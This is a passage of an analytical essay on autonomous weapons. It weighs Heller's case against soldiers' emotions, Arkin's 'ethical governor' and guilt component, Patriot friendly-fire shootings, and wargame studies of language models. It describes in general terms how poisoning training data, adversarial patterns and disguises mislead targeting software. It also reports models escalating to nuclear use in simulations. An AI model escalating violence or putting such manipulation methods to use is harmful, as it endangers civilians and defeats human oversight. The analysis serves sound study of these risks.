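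Salinas worries most that machines would carry out any order. A government that wants to fire on protesters has to reckon with soldiers who may refuse, and people planning a genocide need radicalised troops. Heller replies that engineers may be able to build the basic rules of the law into a weapon so that no commander can override them. The weapon would then not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whereas soldiers, judging by the number of civilians they murder, seem far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it.

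This reply works for an army that wants to obey the law and worries about a rogue officer. But a government planning a massacre would buy weapons without the lock or have its engineers remove it. The lock would be most reliable in armies where illegal orders are already least common. Soldiers rarely refuse illegal orders, and their refusals may also fail, but a dictator cannot rule out refusals by changing software.

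### Heller's replies on compassion

Heller argues, partly on legal grounds, that armies would lose little if their weapons felt no compassion. The law already protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, whatever the attacker feels, so a soldier who spares any other enemy is making an ethical choice that the law does not demand. Heller is right about the law, and this answers critics who claim that machines break it simply by lacking compassion. But his larger aim is to reduce suffering in war, and he concedes in his 2025 article that following the law more closely is not self-evidently the best way to do that. If compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare a child whom the law would let them kill, a machine that follows the law perfectly could still cause more suffering than they would.

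He also argues that compassion rarely has a chance to work. A pilot dropping bombs from 25,000 feet cannot look anyone in the eye, and a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a gunman feels no pity because he thinks he is in danger. When soldiers meet their enemies at close range, Heller says, nearly 90 percent of them will kill if the law allows it. His source, on American soldiers in Vietnam, gives the share who shot at the enemy, some of whom may not have killed or even tried to hit anyone. Still, his reply considerably limits the case for emotion. If most attacks come from a distance, compassion can prevent only a small part of the harm, though fear and anger at close range also cause less of it.

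Heller's central claim is that stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good. He supports it partly with the large number of civilians whom soldiers murder. But many of these massacres are policy. The killers may have hated their victims, but a commander could have given machines the same order, so we cannot assume that removing emotion would prevent all those deaths. Heller also has no figure for the people whom soldiers spared, which his comparison requires.

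Heller's last reply is that mercy can lead to more deaths later. He uses Michael Walzer's example of British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War. They saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire, and decided to scare him off instead of killing him. Their sergeant objected that the man would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews, and that an army in which many soldiers spared the enemy would lose, which would be a disaster if it were defending its country. All of this is possible, but nobody knows what the German did next, and he may have been captured a week later without hurting anyone. Mercy had a more definite consequence for Scharre's team, since the girl reported them and fighters came. Most people would probably still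 think the team was right not to shoot her, and anyone who agrees is not judging only by the number of deaths.

Wilson (2025), a law lecturer, takes nearly the opposite view in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. She grants that emotions lead to revenge killings and cruelty. But she argues that people also need emotions to reason well about right and wrong, and that empathy and caution restrain violence when it is hard to tell who is a civilian or how much harm is too much. She adds that the results of AI are arguably no more predictable than human behaviour. She would let armies use AI only to help people decide.

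Wilson explains how emotion could improve a decision but, like Heller, does not show how often it does so in combat. She relies mostly on philosophers and military ethicists, while Heller cites experiments on the damage done by stress. His evidence is therefore better, but it covers only the harm emotion can do. Researchers can put a soldier under stress on a firing range and count his mistakes, but it is much harder to make him feel real mercy there.

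### Counting the people soldiers spare

In the checkpoint example, sentries wrongly fire on 20 cars a year, 8 of them because of emotion or fatigue. The sentries might also spare 12 harmless cars that their rules allowed them to shoot at, because they could not bring themselves to fire. Robots that followed the same rules without feeling would avoid the 8 mistakes but shoot at the 12 cars, raising the total from 20 to 24. If the sentries had spared only 3 cars, the total would fall to 15. An army investigates at least some of the 20 shootings, but it usually has no record of the cars that were spared.

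To find out which case is closer to the truth, armies would have to record incidents in which soldiers could lawfully have fired but did not. Cameras on drones, vehicles and rifles already film many such incidents. Researchers could then try to establish who the spared person was and whether he later attacked anyone, which would also test Heller's point about the harm mercy can do. They would need to ask the soldiers why they had held their fire, because a sentry who saw a child seat in the back of a car was responding to what he saw as much as to what he felt.

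Investigators of the shootings would have to judge whether a calm, rested person with the same information would have fired. Soldiers will admit to panic only if doing so won't end their careers. In 2022 RAND noted that the US Air Force already investigates accidents without punishing anyone, so that crews learn from them quickly. It suggested investigating harm to civilians in a similar way. At the time, the Pentagon had no organisation dedicated to that work.

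An army could also compare sentries standing at a checkpoint with operators who control a gun there from a safe room, under the same rules of engagement. If the operators shot fewer harmless drivers, this would suggest that fear for one's own life causes more of these shootings than closeness to the driver prevents. The comparison would not show what happens when a commander gives an illegal order. Researchers would have to study that through court records and the testimony of soldiers who refused, and armies that commit massacres seldom release their records.

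## Machine behaviour outside tested conditions

Heller hopes that engineers can build the basic rules of the law into a weapon so that no commander can override them. Arkin's laboratory had already built a prototype of something similar, software called an ethical governor that can stop a robot from firing. It is one of the most detailed attempts to guarantee how an armed robot behaves, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the information the software receives. That information is most likely to be wrong outside tested conditions, in situations that the robot's training and testing did not cover.

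### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a bolt-on component between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its actions. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The governor permits a shot only if people have authorised the robot to use lethal force and someone has accepted responsibility for it.

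If the robot at the checkpoint had a governor, it would deal with an approaching car in these steps:

1. *Perception.* Sensors pick up the car, and recognition software gives it a label, such as "attacker" or "civilian", along with a figure for how certain the label is.
2. *Proposed action.* The control software proposes to fire.
3. *Evidence.* The governor turns the sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
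4. *Certainty.* If the label is not certain enough, the governor blocks the shot. The robot can then move to get a better view.
5. *Prohibitions.* The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the shot.
6. *Obligations.* At least one rule of engagement must also require the attack. Otherwise the robot holds fire, even if nothing forbids it to shoot.
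7. *Proportionality.* The governor searches through the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If it finds no acceptable combination, it blocks the shot.
8. *Permission or suppression.* The proposal goes through to the weapon, or the governor suppresses it and informs the operator which rule applied.

Each prohibition is a short logical formula. The one that protects cultural property forbids the robot to attack if it has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

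Arkin and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation loosely based on a real event. A drone had orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked zones, and it found such a group at a funeral. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor suppressed it because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. The rule protected the mourners because of where they stood, so it would not have protected them at a graveside in an open field. The simulation also supplied the two facts the rule needed, that these were enemy soldiers and that the place was a cemetery.

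In another simulated test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor calculated a release point for the bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The programmers had given it a table of how much civilian harm was acceptable for targets of different importance, and the table allowed this risk. The law has no such table, so people had to decide what "excessive" meant before the drone took off.

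If the governor's facts are correct and its rules express the law correctly, the robot will not break those rules out of panic or spite. This guarantee is valuable, but each check needs a fact that the governor cannot verify for itself.

| Check | Fact the governor needs | What can happen if the fact is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Whether this man is a fighter | The robot shoots a farmer |
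| Protected places | Whether this building is a hospital | No prohibition matches, and the attack goes ahead |
| Surrender | Whether this soldier has given up | The robot shoots a man who is out of the fight |
| Proportionality | How many civilians are inside | The robot accepts an attack that it should reject |

The American crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz had taken off without the list of protected sites. An autonomous weapon's ethical governor that lacked the same data would not have found a rule against the attack either.

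Suppose that on the road where engineers tested the robot, the recognition software confidently labels 1 in 1,000 harmless cars as an attacker. On another road, with different cars and light, it mislabels 20 in 1,000 this way. The governor applies the same rules on both roads, but if no other rule blocks the shots, it lets the robot fire on 20 times as many harmless cars on the second road.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and knows how uncertain each identification is, but write that this is beyond the state of the art "in most situations". They believe that machines will eventually do it better than people because of faster processing, more kinds of sensors and data from many viewpoints. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design, because researchers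 hand in their work and get little feedback.

### A component modelled on guilt

Arkin and colleagues expected that some attacks would go wrong, so they added a component that takes weapons away from the robot after a bad outcome. They modelled it on guilt, because people who feel guilty tend to change their behaviour. The robot's "guilt" is a number that can only rise during a mission, and they point out that the robot does not feel anything.

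After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It compares the result with the damage the governor had predicted. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the number rises by:

*guilt = a × (β − θ)*

β is a weighted sum of the different kinds of harm and can include criticism from the operator. θ is a threshold that people set before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions.

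In one simulated mission, an uncrewed helicopter drops a guided bomb and predicts no harm to civilians. Soldiers nearby then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects that a civilian building is badly damaged. The weights are 1 for each death, 50 for underestimating the deaths and 25 for underestimating the damage to the building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75. The example leaves out the threshold and the operator's criticism, so the calculation is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

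That is enough to switch off the helicopter's bombs, its most destructive weapons. It attacks its next target with a missile and again causes unexpected civilian deaths. The number reaches its maximum of 100, and all the weapons shut down. The helicopter can still scout, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the block.

This safeguard is useful because nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. If several attacks in a row turn out worse than predicted, conditions probably differ from those in the tests, and the robot stops even if nobody knows how they differ. By then, however, people have died. The safeguard also relies on the robot's perception. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a gunman and kills him with one accurate shot, it may record a dead enemy and no harm to civilians, and the number does not change. Taking away the largest weapons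 helps if the robot misjudges the effects of explosions, but not if it aims at the wrong people.

The weights also involve moral choices. In the example, the two deaths add only 1.5 points, while the wrong predictions add 56.25. A single casualty on the robot's own side would disarm it at once, because that weight is infinite. On a mission of high importance, the same bombing would add only 38.5 points. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea, but an army would have to choose real ones. A commander who wanted to keep the weapons firing could set them low.

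### How recognition software gets labels wrong

Recognition software now usually learns from examples. Engineers give it many labelled pictures and adjust it until its labels match the ones people gave. The software picks up whichever patterns went with the label "tank" in those pictures, without being given a definition of a tank, and applies those patterns to every new picture.

Image-recognition software makes errors when new pictures differ from those it was trained on. The American advocacy group ARI, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, gives the example of software trained on aerial images of Houston that would do badly on images of Germany or Russia. It also describes a real case from Project Maven, the American programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage and other images. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Americans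 tried to use Maven to track refugees. Maven was of little use because its training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, so the programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine.

ARI takes this story from a podcast interview and gives no error rates, so the case shows that an advanced military system failed in this way but not how badly. It also shows that people can correct the problem by collecting new data if they notice it and have time. Maven's users could see that its results were poor, but operators cannot do this once a weapon is flying without a radio link.

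An army may also buy software from an ally that trained it on images from a different environment. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, a United Nations study, that a system that passes its tests in a desert may not work as well in snow. They expect security partners to share many models and much training data, so a buyer in a snowy country could receive a weapon that earned its excellent test record in a hot one.

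Some situations are too rare for the software to learn, even in a familiar place. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) mentions decommissioned tanks that stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. Suppose that 1 tank in 10,000 is in a playground. A set of 50,000 tank pictures would then include about five of these, and software that mislabelled only those five as enemy tanks would still be right 99.99 percent of the time. Engineers who looked only at that percentage would hardly notice the error, which could lead a weapon to attack a tank with children on it.

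Surrender has rare forms too. Heller thinks a machine can recognise surrender by classifying visual data, because the legal test depends on visible behaviour such as raised hands or a white flag. He may be right about the usual gestures, but a soldier with a broken arm may raise only one hand, and a soldier who can raise neither may shout instead. If the training data lacks such cases, the software may label these soldiers as still fighting.

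Software can also learn the wrong cue. Suppose engineers train it on pictures of enemy trucks that were all taken at dusk and pictures of civilian trucks that were all taken at noon. The software can then label every picture correctly from the light alone. If the engineers test it on more pictures from the same two collections, it will pass. In battle, it may label a civilian truck as an enemy truck because the picture was taken at dusk.

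A person's sex can also be such a cue. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how software could mistake a civilian man for a combatant if most of the combatants in its training data were men. Being male would help identify combatants in that data, but in a town full of civilians, most men are not fighters. Many frightened soldiers have made the same mistake. The software's advantage is that engineers can test for this error before a battle by comparing how it labels unarmed men and unarmed women, although they first have to suspect that the error exists.

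### Enemies and civilians who adapt

An enemy will deliberately look for errors that turn up only by chance in a test. Suppose a robot mislabels 1 in 1,000 vehicles during testing. If an enemy finds out what those vehicles have in common, he can make all of his own look like that, and the robot's error rate for them could be close to 100 percent.

ARI describes an experiment in which researchers stuck tape on a stop sign in a certain pattern and an image-recognition system confidently labelled it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. An enemy could use similar tricks to hide its own vehicles or, worse, to make a robot attack civilians and so discredit the army that sent it. Such tricks may be harder in battle, where vehicles move through dust and rain, than on a stationary road sign.

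The enemy can also interfere earlier through *data poisoning*, which means slipping false examples into the training data so that the software learns, for instance, to label a certain kind of civilian car as military. If the false examples affect only that kind of car, the robot can still pass ordinary tests. In a *sponge attack*, the enemy floods a system with more input than it can process. A robot that has to classify a hundred decoys may react too slowly to the one real attacker. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that researchers are working on defences against manipulation but have not fully solved the problem.

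Armies have long deceived human soldiers too, with dummy tanks, camouflage and stolen uniforms. Some of these tricks may work less well on machines, since a heat sensor can show that a wooden tank has no warm engine. But an enemy who captures a robot can test disguises on it repeatedly until one works. He cannot do this with a sentry, who might also be suspicious the second time.

Civilians change their behaviour when fighting comes near, without meaning to deceive anyone. They may drive fast at night with their headlights off or load the car with fuel cans. Software trained on peacetime civilian behaviour may mistake them for fighters. In some places, people carry guns openly by custom, and Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that an intelligence system could mistake them for a threat if its training data didn't include this custom.

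The robot itself can cause such changes. Once people hear that it fires on cars that approach too fast, some will drive slowly, and others will turn round as soon as they see it. If the software has learned that attackers turn round to avoid checkpoints, it may now flag the most cautious drivers as possible attackers. No test before the robot's arrival could have included this behaviour, because drivers were still dealing with a human sentry.

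### Air defence at sea and fighting in a town

A gun that protects a ship from missiles avoids most of these problems. On the open sea, a small object flying low and very fast towards the ship is almost certainly a missile, whatever the season or the local customs, because civilians have no reason to move like that. The enemy cannot easily make a missile look harmless, since it has to fly fast and straight to hit the ship.

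In a town, by contrast, a robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from any angle, in poor light and while it is moving. Sparrow adds that it would also have to recognise people without weapons, including children, to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. Recognition software has improved greatly since he wrote this, so telling weapons from similar objects may no longer be the hardest part. But even perfect recognition of rifles would not establish whether a rifle's owner was a fighter or a man who carries a gun as a matter of honour, because that depends on facts about the place and its politics that the image may not show.

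Sparrow doubts that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in towns will be ethical in the foreseeable future. But he accepts that they may identify targets well enough in narrowly restricted roles. This concession carries some weight because he supports a ban for a different reason, which is that he thinks such weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy.

Identifying a target is easy for a machine where few harmless things look or behave like the target, which is not always true at sea. The Vincennes shot down an airliner in a gulf that civilian aircraft crossed every day. Sparrow mentions that neutral warships may pass through an enemy's waters, and a submarine would have to distinguish these and merchant ships from its targets.

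The missions that Arkin (2015) proposed for autonomous weapons differ in how likely the weapons are to encounter civilians. They include defending a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone, attacking snipers, and clearing rooms. Few civilians walk through a fortified border strip, but a family may well be inside a room that is being cleared. In the close-combat course that Biggs and colleagues studied, trained people shot unarmed role players while clearing a building. A machine could therefore do better than people, but these mistakes also show how hard the task is.

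### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what can happen when an army takes a machine's rules from a simple setting and applies them in a crowded one. An operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot for over 35 years when he wrote about it.

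In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer telling him that the company had adapted the Patriot's rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything that came towards Safeguard there would have been a warhead, and in a nuclear war people would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates lower in the sky, where friendly aircraft fly among the threats. Hawley and his colleagues found its rules too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

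When the army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. They shot down no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls. Hawley thinks the army became complacent after this success. In 1992 he tried to persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but he "got nowhere".

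The first shooting came on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery protecting an airfield in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the soldiers acted on the system's recommendation and believed they were defending themselves. The British eventually blamed a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have signalled that the aircraft was friendly, according to a historical account that The National Interest's *Fact* relays.

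Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. About ten days later, a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

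American units fired on 11 targets with the Patriot during the invasion, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Nine were ballistic missiles, which they hit, and the other two, or 18 percent of the targets, were friendly aircraft. The Patriot fired on far less than 18 percent of the friendly aircraft it detected, because many more flew past safely. The National Interest reports that some allied pilots also had to drop chaff, strips that confuse radar, or turn sharply to escape a Patriot radar that had locked onto them.

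Philip Coyle, who had run weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The United States and Britain controlled the sky over Iraq, so almost every aircraft there was theirs. When enemy aircraft are that rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate classifier will be false. If 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy aircraft fly past a battery, and the software labels each correctly 99 percent of the time, it will report about ten friendly aircraft as enemies and probably the real enemy too. About ten of its eleven alarms will then be false. Coyle concluded that if the Patriot could not distinguish an aircraft from a missile, its crews needed much stricter rules.

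An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order led to the second shooting, because he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. He blamed the army for trusting the system naively and not preparing people to supervise it. A general had asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which few people could do.

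From these incidents, defenders of autonomous weapons can cite the human decision to use automatic mode and an officer's badly understood order, while critics can cite the machine's wrong label both times. A fully autonomous Patriot would have had the same wrong labels and nobody to question them, so removing the crews would probably not have saved these aircraft. Human pilots also made such mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

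ARI notes that older systems such as the Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, which engineers can trace after an accident. The shootings therefore show that a machine can fail outside the conditions it was built for even without a neural network, though a neural network would have made the cause harder to find.

### What the drones in Ukraine show

The drones that Ukraine and Russia use in large numbers have mostly had an easier task than the Patriot. In last-mile autonomy, the software only has to track a target that a pilot has marked, such as a truck. It doesn't have to identify the truck as military, or even as a truck. Its typical mistake would be to lose the truck behind smoke and follow something else. A high success rate at this task would be weak evidence that the same software could choose targets.

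The success rate of AI-guided strikes is hard to know. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes for 2026, but that figure counts only successes. If 100 of 200 drones hit their targets in January and 1,000 of 4,000 did in a later month, hits would have risen tenfold while the success rate fell from 50 to 25 percent. The real success rate may equally have gone up. A manufacturer's success rate needs similar scrutiny, because it depends on who chose the targets, whether anyone was jamming the drone, and whether the company left out flights that failed early.

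The strike on Zaporizhzhia is more informative about drones that pick their own targets, because investigators recovered the code. But the published findings do not show whether the software had worked better in tests, or whether wind, damage or poor guidance caused the miss. Without knowing what the Russians had tested, it is not possible to call the miss a failure outside tested conditions.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that Ukrainian systems typically do not choose their own targets. There may therefore be thousands of attacks in which software successfully guided the weapon only in the last seconds for every one in which it chose the target. Those successes cannot simply count as evidence that software can choose targets successfully.

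### Whether people notice that something is strange

In response to worries about how autonomous weapons will behave in unfamiliar situations, Heller argues that no army can train its soldiers for everything either, and that a machine can practise far more than a soldier because it doesn't need food, sleep or time with family. He adds that mistaking a pickup for a tank is the same kind of error whether a person or a machine makes it, and that people make it often.

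This reply shows that nobody can demand that a machine be tested in every possible situation, since no soldier has been. But the variety of practice situations matters more than their number. A robot could practise at a simulated checkpoint ten million times and never meet a driver who stops to help an injured dog, if the simulator's builders didn't think of it. A new recruit has never practised that situation either, but he has known about dogs and people since childhood.

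People can also notice that they do not understand what they see, and stop. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan did this when they saw brightly coloured clothes, although they had no rule about clothes. Software trained only to recognise vehicles would probably not have stopped.

But people do not always stop. The gunship crew over Kunduz found an empty field at their coordinates and went on to attack a hospital. The crew of the Vincennes considered that the aircraft might be civilian and fired anyway. The pilots in Uruzgan did stop, but only after they had killed people. Sleep loss also makes people worse at dealing with the unexpected, so the sentry copes with it less well in his fourteenth hour than in his first.

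Whether people can stop in time depends partly on how long they have. ARI draws on research into how drivers take over from self-driving cars, among other work, and concludes that people can hardly understand a situation in less than about three seconds and that their understanding improves until about seven. It therefore proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. The exact numbers may not carry over from drivers in a laboratory to soldiers under fire, but if a robot allows only one second for a decision, the sentry's ability to notice something odd is of little use.

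Heller's comparison therefore depends on how often soldiers recognise an unfamiliar situation and hold back, and how often machines do. Nobody has measured this for soldiers in combat, and in the known cases some held back and others did not. The evidence shows at most that people sometimes stop for reasons nobody gave them in advance. A machine can do something similar only if its designers give it a way to detect unfamiliar input.

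### Machines that detect unfamiliar input

The governor's certainty threshold may provide such a safeguard. The robot holds fire if its software assigns a probability below, say, 95 percent that a car is attacking. This works if the software is right in about 95 of every 100 cases to which it assigns 95 percent. Engineers can check this on pictures like those in the training data, but the figure may be badly wrong on others.

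One reason is that many classifiers divide 100 percent among a fixed set of labels, for example "civilian car", "military vehicle" and "attacker". If a carnival float comes down the road, the program has no label for it but must still divide the 100 percent. If the float shares a few features with a military vehicle, that label may get 97 percent. This figure in effect compares "military vehicle" only with the other two labels, and leaves out the possibility that the float is something else.

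Engineers can add a separate test for this. One method measures how far a new picture lies from the pictures in the training data. Another runs several differently trained programs and treats strong disagreement between them as a warning. Both can catch a carnival float, but they are less useful when something that is dangerous to misidentify looks ordinary. The girls in Kunar who carried metal sickles looked like armed men to the American soldiers, and software trained on many pictures of armed men might also have classed them as familiar.

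Such a test also has to balance false alarms against missed detections. Suppose 1,000 cars come to the checkpoint and 10 of them are unlike anything in the training data. A detector that catches 8 of these 10 and misses 2, but also flags 5 percent of the ordinary cars, will raise about 58 alarms, of which about 50 are false. If each alarm only makes the robot hold fire and call the sentry, this is acceptable on a quiet road. During an attack, the sentry will not have time for 58 alarms and may start to ignore them.

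ARI concluded in 2026 that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify these failures as they happen. ARI is an advocacy group, but Persi Paoli and colleagues, who are more favourable to military AI, also treat unfamiliar scenarios and deliberate manipulation as unsolved problems. Detection can reduce mistakes and still be too unreliable to replace testing under the actual conditions of use.

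Arkin is right that a robot can take the risk of waiting, so a designer can make it hold fire whenever something seems unfamiliar. This is a good option at a checkpoint where nobody is behind the robot. On a warship, holding fire against an unfamiliar missile could get the whole crew killed. An enemy who learns that the robot will not fire on anything it does not recognise can also get a car bomb past it by disguising the car, for example with paper flowers.

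## Language models and AI agents in military decisions

The recognition software in the checkpoint robot picks a label for each car from a fixed list. A *language model*, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, takes instructions in ordinary words and can answer with anything that people write, including a recommendation to attack. ARI cites press reports that the American military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside its Maven system during the 2026 war with Iran.

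### How a language model reaches an answer

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, then adjusts it to give answers people rate highly. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. The same question can get different answers because an early difference in wording, such as "The ship may be" instead of "The ship is", can change what follows.

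An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a drone's controls. Given a goal, it chooses a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. Suppose an officer tells an agent to keep the checkpoint road safe tonight. It might read the patrol reports, send up a drone, check the pictures and recommend closing the road. The officer hasn't specified many details, such as what to do about ambulances, so the agent has to decide them.

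Longer plans also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they cannot undo a missile launch.

### Wargames with language models

Researchers test language models in wargames, in which players act as the leaders of countries in a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons.

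*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in a simulation of eight imaginary countries dealing with each other over 14 days. In each run, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played three scenarios ten times. Every model escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the paper's escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not easily predict when this would happen.

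GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in these games. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and more obedient did so in about 7 percent, and once produced the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." This suggests that an army that removed this training could get a much more dangerous system.

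Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players. They recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams to play a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan, in which an AI weapon accidentally kills Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

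On the remaining actions, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The simulated team members also agreed with each other in what the researchers call "farcical harmony", so an army can't assume that a language model playing six officers provides six independent judgments.

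These models are now old, but Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each game, two models, or two copies of one model, led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

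In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule replaced its choice with a more extreme one. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing badly. Their least aggressive action was to return to the starting position.

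This is good evidence that such models can treat nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool in a game, but weaker evidence of how they compare with people. No humans played Payne's game, and human players also know that nobody will really die. Payne gave the imaginary leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable", and in some scenarios told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again, so a model that followed its instructions well would behave aggressively.

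### The same question asked five times

An army could give a language model the kind of noise audit that Kahneman and his co-authors recommend for people. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five models in a similar way, letting them answer in their own words. The models' recommendations differed in substance, not just in wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent. Answers varied less when the models responded to a specific incident than when they had only a general description of the crisis, perhaps because fewer responses to the incident made sense.

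*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, was a much larger test. It put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, the models advised a nuclear-armed country to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The table shows how often a model's answers to the same crisis question agreed.

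| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

For about a quarter of the crisis questions, whether an adviser saw a model recommend a nuclear threat or strike would depend on which of the five runs they read. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but this probably explains little of the variation, because an option's position on the list had only a slight effect on the models' choices in the crisis questions.

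Replacing a moody sentry with a language model would therefore not remove variability as a simple program would. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unknown whether the models vary more than people. Human experts may disagree with one another just as much. A single expert asked the same question five times would probably give the same answer each time, but partly because he would remember it, whereas each run of a model starts with no memory of the earlier ones.

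An army could reduce this variability by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This might remove many of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, since 78 percent of them came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. But it would not remove a recommendation that a model gives every time. Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also recommended actually using nuclear weapons more often than the other models, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

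Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers here. Payne's figure of 95 percent is much higher partly because it counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each made 16 decisions with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use each time, nuclear weapons would be used in almost half of the games. The rest of the difference may come from the game itself, in which each side was trying to win against an opponent that kept escalating. A low rate on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would avoid nuclear use while managing a crisis for days.

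### Reliability has risen more slowly than ability

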